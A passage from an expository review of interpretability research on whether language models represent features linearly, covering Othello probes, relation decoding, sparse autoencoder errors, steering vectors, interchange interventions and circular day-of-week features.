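Theory gives reasons to expect linear features, but experiments are needed to determine which features of a trained model are linear. The most direct method is to record the model's activations on many inputs and train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on them. This method has produced some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, as well as the best-known apparent counterexample that turned out not to be one.

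### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player encloses a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the enclosed discs flip to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on sequences of moves from such games, only to predict a legal next move. The network has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, and each of its 60 tokens stands for a square on which a player can move. Its training data contained only the moves, with no description of the rules or the board.

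Li and colleagues tested whether the network had learned to keep track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe was right about 62 per cent of the time at the first of the eight points they tested, and never much more than 75 per cent. A probe with a hidden layer of ReLUs reached almost 99 per cent. They concluded that the network represents the board, but non-linearly.

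In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe did better than the earlier non-linear one at every point in the network.

| Probe and labels | First point | Second | Fifth | Seventh |
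|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

For comparison, guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game is right 61.8 per cent of the time, and a linear probe on an untrained network is right about 35 per cent of the time.

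A linear probe can succeed with the labels "mine" and "yours" but fail with "black" and "white". For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is the product m·p, with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores m and p along two separate directions. A linear probe can then read m, but it can't read the colour, because black discs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the plane of m and p, white discs lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the two pairs. A probe with two ReLUs can read the colour, because ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones.

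This also explains the 75 per cent ceiling. The board fills from four discs to 64, so on average slightly more than half the squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

Later work suggests that the result holds for other probes and networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last, and finds that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of OthelloGPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models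 had learned very similar board features.

### Why a non-linear code is hard to establish

Li and colleagues correctly found that the colour of a disc has no linear representation in OthelloGPT. This result still stands under Lee and colleagues' definition, which ties each claim to a specific feature. The mistake was to infer that the network uses a non-linear code for the board. That follows only if the network works with colour itself, but colour could be computed from other features that are linear. Ruling this out would require checking every other way of describing the board, and nobody has a complete list.

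Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from physics. Suppose a model of the physical world contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron is a linear representation of squared distance, though one could also call it a non-linear representation of distance. The square may be the more natural quantity for the model to store, since Newton's law of gravity divides by it.

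Every direction in activation space linearly represents some property of the input, namely whatever its dot product measures. If any relabelling were allowed, non-linearity would therefore be impossible to prove, so a new choice of features needs support beyond the success of its own probe. "Mine" and "yours" have such support. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the board is described in these terms. Some of OthelloGPT's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. When Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the activations to change a disc's owner, the predicted moves fitted the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

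The Othello case therefore weakens claims of non-linearity that rest only on a failed linear probe. It weakens such claims less when the network is small enough, and the task simple enough, for researchers to test most of the plausible alternatives.

### Readable but not necessarily used

OthelloGPT also shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether a network uses the information being probed. If OthelloGPT always worked out the board first and then chose legal moves from it, the correct board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were readable first, increasingly so towards the end. The network must therefore have some other way to find these moves. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule of thumb may be enough.

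Changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network apparently uses more than one method at once. Reading the board with a probe does not reveal this, even at 99 per cent accuracy.

### Place, time and truth

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models. According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, the accuracy of these probes stops improving about halfway through the network. Other studies in the survey found linear representations of truthfulness in three sizes of LLaMA-2, of sentiment in film reviews, and of liberal and conservative viewpoints. This work, most of it from 2023 to 2025, made the linear representation hypothesis credible for properties that no single word expresses.

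However, a probe can score well by measuring something other than the property it was meant to detect. If the true statements in its training set also tend to be more familiar, a probe for truth may partly measure familiarity, and its accuracy will fall on statements that are familiar but false, or true but unfamiliar. Testing it on new examples from the same collection won't reveal this, because they share the same correlation, so the probe also needs to be tested in a context where true statements aren't more familiar.

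Isha Agarwal, Saharsha Navani and Fazl Barez (2025) studied how well probing and steering generalise across scenarios for six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues report that both methods worked best in the fifteenth of 28 layers. The middle of the network is therefore a sensible place to look, but each scenario could still have a different direction there. According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), Giovanni Valer and colleagues (2026) showed that the linearity of relations such as the one between a country and its capital varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

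### Facts as linear maps

Most probing studies examine one feature or a handful, chosen because the researchers hoped to find them. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) instead covers 47 relations with more than 10,000 examples. The relations include facts ("Miles Davis plays the trumpet"), common knowledge ("bananas are yellow"), word forms and stereotypes.

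Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s in many non-linear steps. Hernandez and colleagues replaced all of them with a single linear map and a constant:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The name stands for linear relational embedding. For each of eight example subjects, Hernandez and colleagues computed the model's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in o for any very small change in s. They averaged the eight Jacobians to get W. The constant b makes the approximation exact, on average, at the examples. W alone underestimates how much o changes, and the factor β, which is larger than 1, corrects for this.

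They then applied the map to new subjects and measured how often its most likely token matched the model's, a rate they call faithfulness. They counted only facts that the model got right. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 48 per cent of the relations had a map that reproduced the answers for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, faithfulness stayed below 6 per cent, although GPT-J had given the correct name for every company in the test.

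The maps are more general than a fixed offset like the one from "king" to "queen". Adding one fixed vector to s did clearly worse than using the matrix, so most relations are not simple offsets. Applying the same method to the subject's initial word vector also did worse. The early layers apparently add facts about Miles Davis to the vector for his name, and a linear map can then extract some of those facts.

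The failures are harder to interpret, as in Othello. Hernandez and colleagues also tried a linear regression, but eight examples cannot determine a matrix with millions of entries, so a better linear map may exist for some of these relations. The study is still informative about the strong hypothesis because it tested a varied list of relations and reported the failures as well as the successes. About half of the relations had a good linear approximation.

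### Frequency in the training data

Lee and colleagues single out work by Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) because it asks *when* linear relations form, where most studies add one more example or counterexample. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subject and object of each fact occur together in the training data of GPT-J and of two models called OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They compared these counts with a second measure from Hernandez and colleagues, called causality. To compute it, one inverts the map to find the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar":

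Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o′ is the last-layer activation for a guitarist. One then adds Δs to s and checks whether the model now predicts "guitar". The causality of a relation is the proportion of such edits that succeed.

Relations whose subjects and objects often occurred together scored much higher. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above a threshold of about 1,100 joint occurrences for GPT-J, 2,000 for the larger OLMo and 4,400 for the smaller one. For example, the map from countries to their capitals was linear, while the map from companies to their chief executives, which occur together less often, was not. Some relations below these thresholds were linear too. The association held throughout training, so it doesn't merely reflect the greater capability of a fully trained model. Linearity also correlated strongly with the model's accuracy when its prompt included a few examples.

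Researchers tend to test well-known facts and common concepts, for which examples are easy to collect. If frequency alone explained linearity, their success rate would overstate how much of a model's knowledge is linear. But the evidence linking frequency to linearity is correlational, and Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether frequent co-occurrence causes linearity and whether it is the only factor.

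Rohweder and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it is. They repeated the measurements on OLMo 3, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, for the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities such as people, countries and companies. Faithfulness again varied widely, from 87.5 per cent for capitals to 7.5 per cent for a person's father. The rank correlation between faithfulness and joint frequency was only 0.46, which doesn't directly contradict Merullo and colleagues, because they measured causality. But the frequency of the object alone correlated more strongly, at 0.57, and a third quantity more strongly still.

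Salience is how readily the model would produce an answer about a subject before anyone asks a specific question. To measure it, Rohweder and colleagues computed average Jacobians for the prompt "{} is known for", with other subjects of the same type in the gap. They applied these to the subject's activation and recorded how highly the resulting scores ranked the model's answer to the actual question, such as "Paris" for France. The procedure uses no information about the relation, yet its result correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. They conclude that linearity depends mostly on the answer's salience. In the six other models they tested, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In three of these, a simpler readout that applies the model's final map directly to the subject's activation predicted faithfulness better, though only barely in one. Salience may also be connected to frequency,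 since a model could learn to associate France strongly with Paris because the two often occur together.

One experiment in the paper bears on addition, the first part of Olah's definition. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, Rohweder and colleagues split the linear maps for capitals and largest cities into a constant shared by all countries and a term that varies by country. The complete capital map gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22. The capital map's constant added to the country term from the largest-city map also gave 12, while the constant alone gave none. The constant seems to represent the question and the country term seems to represent information about the country, so that adding them gives the answer.

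The paper also shows that faithfulness scores can be misleadingly high or low. The score compares only the first token of each answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University", so a map can score well without distinguishing one university from another. A map can also score poorly because the vector represents something other than the intended person. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the readout's top token was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for that field. The map may therefore fail on his profession.

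### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Probing cannot establish the strong hypothesis, because a probe can find only what someone thinks to look for. Nanda and colleagues, for example, discovered that OthelloGPT also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped, but only because they trained a probe for it.

Sparse autoencoders partly remove this limitation, since people interpret their directions only after training. Lee and colleagues mention early examples, including a direction for words beginning with "w" in a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But an autoencoder always describes an activation as a sum of directions, even if the model didn't compose it that way. It might split a non-linear feature into many small linear pieces. The part of the activation that it fails to reproduce is of special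 interest because it might contain a non-linear feature.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this part in the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They write x for the activation and Sae(x) for the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the error is x − Sae(x). Using 150,000 activations, they fitted the matrix B for which Bx best predicts the error, and they tested it on another 97,000. This divides the error into two parts:

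- the *linear error* Bx, which a linear map can predict from the activation;
- the *nonlinear error* x − Sae(x) − Bx, which is what remains.

B explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. It would have explained none if the errors were random noise. As autoencoders grew larger with the number of active directions held fixed, the linear part of the error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same. If this trend continues, making autoencoders larger will not remove the nonlinear part.

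Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error contains features the autoencoder has not learned yet, along with parts of the space that it consistently fails to learn. They think the nonlinear error contains few missing features, and they tested this in several ways. The squared length of a sum of nearly orthogonal features is roughly the sum of their squared strengths. If each feature has a typical strength when active, a linear function of the activation can predict this sum. Such a function predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, which Engels and colleagues call reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis, but it did notably less well for the nonlinear error. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained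 on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Finally, a better method of choosing the active directions reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly affected the nonlinear part.

When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, both the nonlinear error and the rest of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

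The nonlinear error measures how far the autoencoder's output departs from a linear function of its input, not how much of the model's activity is nonlinear. Since x is a linear function of itself, any nonlinearity in x − Sae(x) must come from Sae(x). Even a perfectly linear feature can therefore produce nonlinear error. Suppose a feature lies on a single line and has strengths between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder reproduces strengths above 0.3 exactly but sets weaker ones to zero. The error then rises with the strength up to 0.3 and drops to zero beyond it, which no linear function can match.

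The linear error is also a poor guide to the shape of the missing features. If an autoencoder missed the whole plane that contains a circular feature, the error would be the activation's component in that plane. A linear map could predict this component exactly, even though the feature needs two dimensions.

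## Evidence from changing activations

A probe can succeed on a feature that the network never uses, so researchers also change activations and observe the output. These interventions are most convincing when researchers predict the new output in advance, since almost any large change to an activation will disturb the output somehow. Researchers could make such predictions when they edited OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board, because the rules of the game determined which moves should become legal.

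### The difference-of-means vector

Contrastive activation addition, a widely studied steering method, starts from pairs of texts, one of which shows a behaviour while the other doesn't. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the i-th pair at a given layer, the steering vector for n pairs is

s = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages over the two kinds of text. While the model runs, researchers replace its activation a at that layer with a + λs, where λ sets the strength of the intervention. If the model represents the behaviour along one line and everything else is balanced between the two kinds of text, the averages differ only along that line, and s recovers its direction.

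Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues shifted the sentiment of a model's text with a vector from a single pair, "Love" and "Hate". Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced the averaged version in 2024 and used it to steer two sizes of LLaMA-2's chat model on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Large values of λ made the text worse. Braun (2025) recounts this work in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and examines why the method often fails.

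Braun used the LLaMA-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. For example, one question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. In the pair of texts for this question, the one that shows impatience ends with the letter of the first option, and the other ends with the letter of the second. Braun recorded activations at the final letter for 250 pairs, in the thirteenth of 32 layers, and tested the resulting vector on 500 new questions that stopped just before the answer. Braun measured the effect on each question as the change in the log-odds of the answer that matches the behaviour against the other answer.

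For the six behaviours that responded best, the average effect was between 2.1 and 3.2, depending on the form of the training texts. A shift of this size multiplies the odds of the matching answer by 8 to 23.

### How often steering fails

Steering made the matching answer less likely on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. For the six best behaviours it was between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent, depending on the training texts. For the six worst it was around half, and some forms of training text gave a negative average effect. Daniel Tan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), where steering pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way in several of 40 datasets.

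A vector that has nothing to do with the behaviour would also fail about half the time. For example, a vector that only makes the letter B more likely would appear to work when B is the impatient answer and backfire when A is. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues traced part of the unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, which persisted even with balanced training data.

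Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between s and the differences aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ for individual pairs. The other is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the line through μ⁺ and μ⁻. If m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions on this line and v₊ and v₋ the variances, the measure of separation is

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

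For two bell-shaped distributions with equal variance, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 2 per cent of activations when d′ is 4 and 31 per cent when d′ is 1. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

Agreement was modest even for the behaviours that responded best. Their individual differences were about twice as long as s, and those for the behaviours that responded worst were more than four times as long. The average component of the differences along s is exactly the length of s. Since the differences for each behaviour had similar lengths, these ratios imply average cosines with s of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the method itself, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes s shorter, so it moves activations less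 at the same λ. A shorter s cannot easily explain the reversals, which depend mainly on the direction of s.

### Non-linear codes and unsuitable vectors

Braun attributes the failures to using a constant offset for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. In a shorter account of the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues conclude more cautiously that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

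Two checks make a simple estimation error less likely. First, the vectors were stable, since for most behaviours a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. Second, Braun tried seven forms of training text, some with instructions or worked examples. None was clearly better than the rest, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. Some of these texts ended before the answer, where the vector has to act, so the usual practice of recording activations after the answer isn't the main problem either.

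Vectors for the same behaviour derived from different forms of text had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular, although their average effects were similar. This is possible because a steering vector needs only some component that favours the right answer. For example, if the log-odds depend only on the first of two coordinates, then (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same effect even though they are perpendicular. A successful steering vector may therefore differ greatly from the direction along which the model represents the behaviour.

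Steering can also fail when every feature involved is linear. In the question about money, whether the final letter shows impatience depends on which option it stands for. Suppose the activation stores the chosen letter along one direction and the order of the options along another, and the model has not yet combined them. Changing the answer from patient to impatient then moves the activation towards B in some questions and towards A in others. If both orders are equally common, the movements cancel and s is zero. The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello also failed because the label is a product of two linear features. Nobody has shown that this explains Braun's worst cases, but the experiments don't rule it out.

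Braun also trained two standard linear classifiers on the activations, and both separated the two kinds almost completely, even for behaviours that responded poorly. This result is not evidence that the behaviours were linearly readable, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 1,000 points in general position however they are labelled.

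The failures count against the assumption that every behaviour people can name has one direction that works on every input. They are weaker evidence against linear representation, since the model may have no single feature that corresponds to a label such as "willingness to use social engineering". An intervention that uses the shape of a non-linear code, such as steering along a curve, would be stronger evidence for that code if it succeeded where the best constant vector failed. Braun's evidence also comes only from multiple-choice questions given to one model, released in 2023.

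### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's activation on one input, the base, with the same part of its activation on another input, the source. The network then continues with the altered activation. If the replaced part encodes a particular variable, the output should be what the network would produce for the base if that variable had the value it has in the source.

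Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the network has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that it stores x₁ and x₂ separately before combining them. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer from "false" to "true".

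| Case | (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |
| Base with the source's h₁ | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |
| Base with the source's x₁, swapped after rotation | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the first neuron fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both. Rotating the activation back gives two new coordinates:

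y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward again gives (0.60, 1.28). The network then outputs "true", as predicted. It does store the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

### Searching for the right subspace

In the example, the weights reveal the right rotation. In a larger network, researchers have to search for it. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, does this with gradient descent:

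1. Choose a variable that the network might store, and write down an algorithm that uses it.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
3. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, which is random at first.
4. Copy a chosen set of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
5. Rotate the result back, let the network finish its computation, and compare its output with the correct one.
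6. Adjust R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat.

If m is a list with 1 for every coordinate to copy and 0 for the others, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, the new activation is

h′ = Rᵀ[m ⊙ Rh_source + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh_base]

An equivalent form is

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P projects onto the subspace that the copied coordinates span. The intervention therefore adds a vector, as steering does, but this vector depends on the two inputs and takes its length from them. Nobody has to choose a strength λ.

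The original method requires researchers to try different numbers of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the list m along with the rotation, by allowing the values in m to fall between 0 and 1 during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a general formulation in which each variable of the algorithm has its own subspace, and another subspace holds activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study.

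*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to networks that read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it, treating the token at each position as a variable. For example, the base might be "x d y c" and the source "b w a z". If each position has its own subspace in the hidden state, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source to the base should make the network produce "b d a c". Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, with the assignment learned together with the rotation. Positions could therefore have subspaces of different sizes, and unassigned coordinates could hold other information, such as the length of the sequence.

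### What a successful swap shows

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Experiments can't test every intervention, so a perfect measured score shows only that a linear subspace is sufficient for the inputs tested.

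Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, the search found subspaces for these two intermediate results in the first layer, with an accuracy of 100 per cent. An exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent. When they looked for a subspace that held the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 50 per cent. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation.

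Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. In the ninth layer, the search found a subspace of 256 dimensions that appeared to store whether the first word implies the second, again with 100 per cent accuracy. But a further rotation divided this subspace into separate parts for the identities of the two words, with up to 98 per cent accuracy. The subspace apparently stored the words themselves, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so the first result could not show which of the two the subspace stored. In the network that compared pairs, a further rotation did not divide the subspace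 for equality into the identities of the objects, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

The size of the subspace also matters, because copying all the coordinates always reproduces the source's output, whatever code the network uses. A swap is informative only if it leaves the base's other variables intact, as in the sequence example, where "d" and "c" must stay unchanged. Even then, it doesn't show how the variable's values are arranged within the subspace. They could lie on a line, on a circle or on an irregular set of points, so a successful swap isn't evidence for one-dimensional features or for the scaling that Olah's definition requires.

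A flexible search may also find structure that training didn't create. Geiger and colleagues applied their search to untrained networks, which performed the task at chance. In small networks, the search did no better than chance, but the search's accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A very wide random network apparently contains enough accidental structure for a search over rotations to find. High scores in wide networks therefore need to be compared with scores from an untrained network of the same size.

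### What a failed swap shows

If the search fails, the network may store the variable non-linearly, but gradient descent may also have missed a suitable rotation, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or number of coordinates. They may also have chosen the wrong variable. For example, a network that repeats sequences could store overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens and have no separate subspace for each token, so Csordás and colleagues tested pairs as well as single tokens. Geiger and colleagues point out that the method also works in principle with invertible non-linear maps instead of rotations, though the extra freedom creates other problems.

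When a search for linear subspaces fails, researchers can check whether the search method is at fault by running it on a similar network that is likely to have a linear code. Csordás and colleagues needed such a control because they found no subspaces for tokens or pairs in their smallest networks, whose hidden states have 48 or 64 entries. These networks use autoregressive decoding, in which each output token becomes the next input. The control networks had the same sizes and task but did not receive their outputs as inputs.

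In control networks with 64 entries in the hidden state, swaps of pairs succeeded 95 per cent of the time and swaps of single tokens 37 per cent. The search can therefore find a linear code in a hidden state of this size, so its failure on the original networks is much more informative. It could still have missed a linear code of a different form. In control networks with 48 entries, swaps of pairs succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, although the paper's appendix describes them as successful at all sizes. These networks also didn't learn the task well, so they are weak evidence of whether the search would have worked.

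## Circles, helices and curves in language models

In the original form of the hypothesis, all the values of a feature lie on one line. Some properties don't fit well on a line. For example, the days of the week repeat, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and the last digits of whole numbers repeat every ten numbers. Since 2024, researchers have found such properties represented on circles, helices and other curves in language models, and in some cases they have worked out how the models use these representations to compute.

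### When a feature needs a plane

A plane in activation space is easy to find, because any two one-dimensional features span one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore set conditions that a feature has to meet before it counts as multi-dimensional. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set. The feature is reducible if rotating and shifting these lists can split them into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

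- *Separable.* The two parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place, which occur together but are separate features.
- *Mixture.* The distribution consists of two pieces that don't overlap, and one of them has fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog are an example if each breed has its own axis, since a text about a poodle then has the value zero on every other axis.

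A feature that can't be split in either of these ways is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. For any rotation of the axes, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates are never independent. There is also no straight line that contains a large share of the points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility:

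S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the smallest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part helps predict the other. M is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band, whose position depends on v and c and whose width depends on ε. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

They also rewrite the formula for superposition. Each feature vector Wᵢ becomes a matrix Vᵢ with one column per dimension of the feature, and the activation becomes Σ Vᵢfᵢ. The number of nearly orthogonal subspaces that fit into d dimensions still grows exponentially with d, but the exponent they can guarantee shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If the guaranteed number is close to the true maximum, training should strongly favor representing each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

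### Finding the circles

Sparse autoencoders express activations as sums of single directions, but they can still reveal a circle. If the autoencoder used two directions to span the circle's plane, it would need both for nearly every point. Training penalises activating many directions at once, so it tends to produce many directions spread around the circle, with only the nearest few active for each point. Neighbouring directions are separated by small angles, so a clustering algorithm can pick them out as a group.

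Engels and colleagues clustered about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early open language model, into 1,000 groups. They reconstructed activations from each group's directions alone and found that days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order. When they ranked the groups by a combination of the two measures of irreducibility, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. In Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they inspected about 2,000 groups and again found circles for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible feature. They suggest that their clustering might miss some features, that most multi-dimensional features might need more than two dimensions, or that there might not be many such features.

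Taken literally, the definition would also classify seven separate rays, one per weekday, as a mixture, because each ray is a one-dimensional piece. It therefore matters whether activations also fall between the days. In Mistral, the word "winter" activates a region between January and December. Adding "very early on" before a day moves the activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" moves it towards the next. The circle apparently represents time as a continuous quantity.

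### Adding days by rotation

A circle makes it possible to add days without a separate step for the end of the week. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day α at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Adding β days means rotating this point by the angle 2πβ/7. If A is the angle of the starting day and B the angle of the rotation, the new coordinates are

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

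sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Friday is day 4, at (−0.90, −0.43). Five days is an angle of 257°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The formulas give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of day 2, Wednesday. If the days were on a line instead, 4 + 5 would give 9, and the model would still have to subtract 7 to get 2.

No single steering vector can move every day of the week forward by the same number of days. The step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97), while the step from Friday to Sunday is (1.52, −0.35), which points in nearly the opposite direction. For a fixed number of days, though, a single matrix works for every starting day. If the number of days also varies, the model has to multiply the coordinates of two activations, which requires a non-linear computation.

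To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so it can't use them for this task.

Mistral's errors don't look like those of a clean rotation. It missed all seven questions about adding seven days, although a full turn leaves every point where it was. But when adding twelve months, it missed only the question about January.

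### Editing the circle

To test whether the circle affects the answer, Engels and colleagues trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to that day's position on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from the rest of the activation. For example, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer to "Two days from Monday is" from Wednesday to Saturday.

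In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this intervention had almost the same effect on the answers as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing the five largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. That comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the circle, because replacing the principal components left the rest of the activation in place. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

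The probe was trained on labelled days, so the circle might have come from that training rather than from the model. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the edits in layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane that the autoencoder had found without labels. After these edits, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one, compared with 2.58 higher with the trained probe. When they moved both probes from layer 8 to layer 6 without retraining, the autoencoder's plane still gave the new answer a lead of 2.32, while the trained probe had no useful effect.

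These experiments show that the models use a circle to represent the starting day. After removing what the starting day and the duration could explain separately, Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in Mistral's later layers. They did not show in the same detail how the layers in between get from one circle to the other.

### Numbers on a helix

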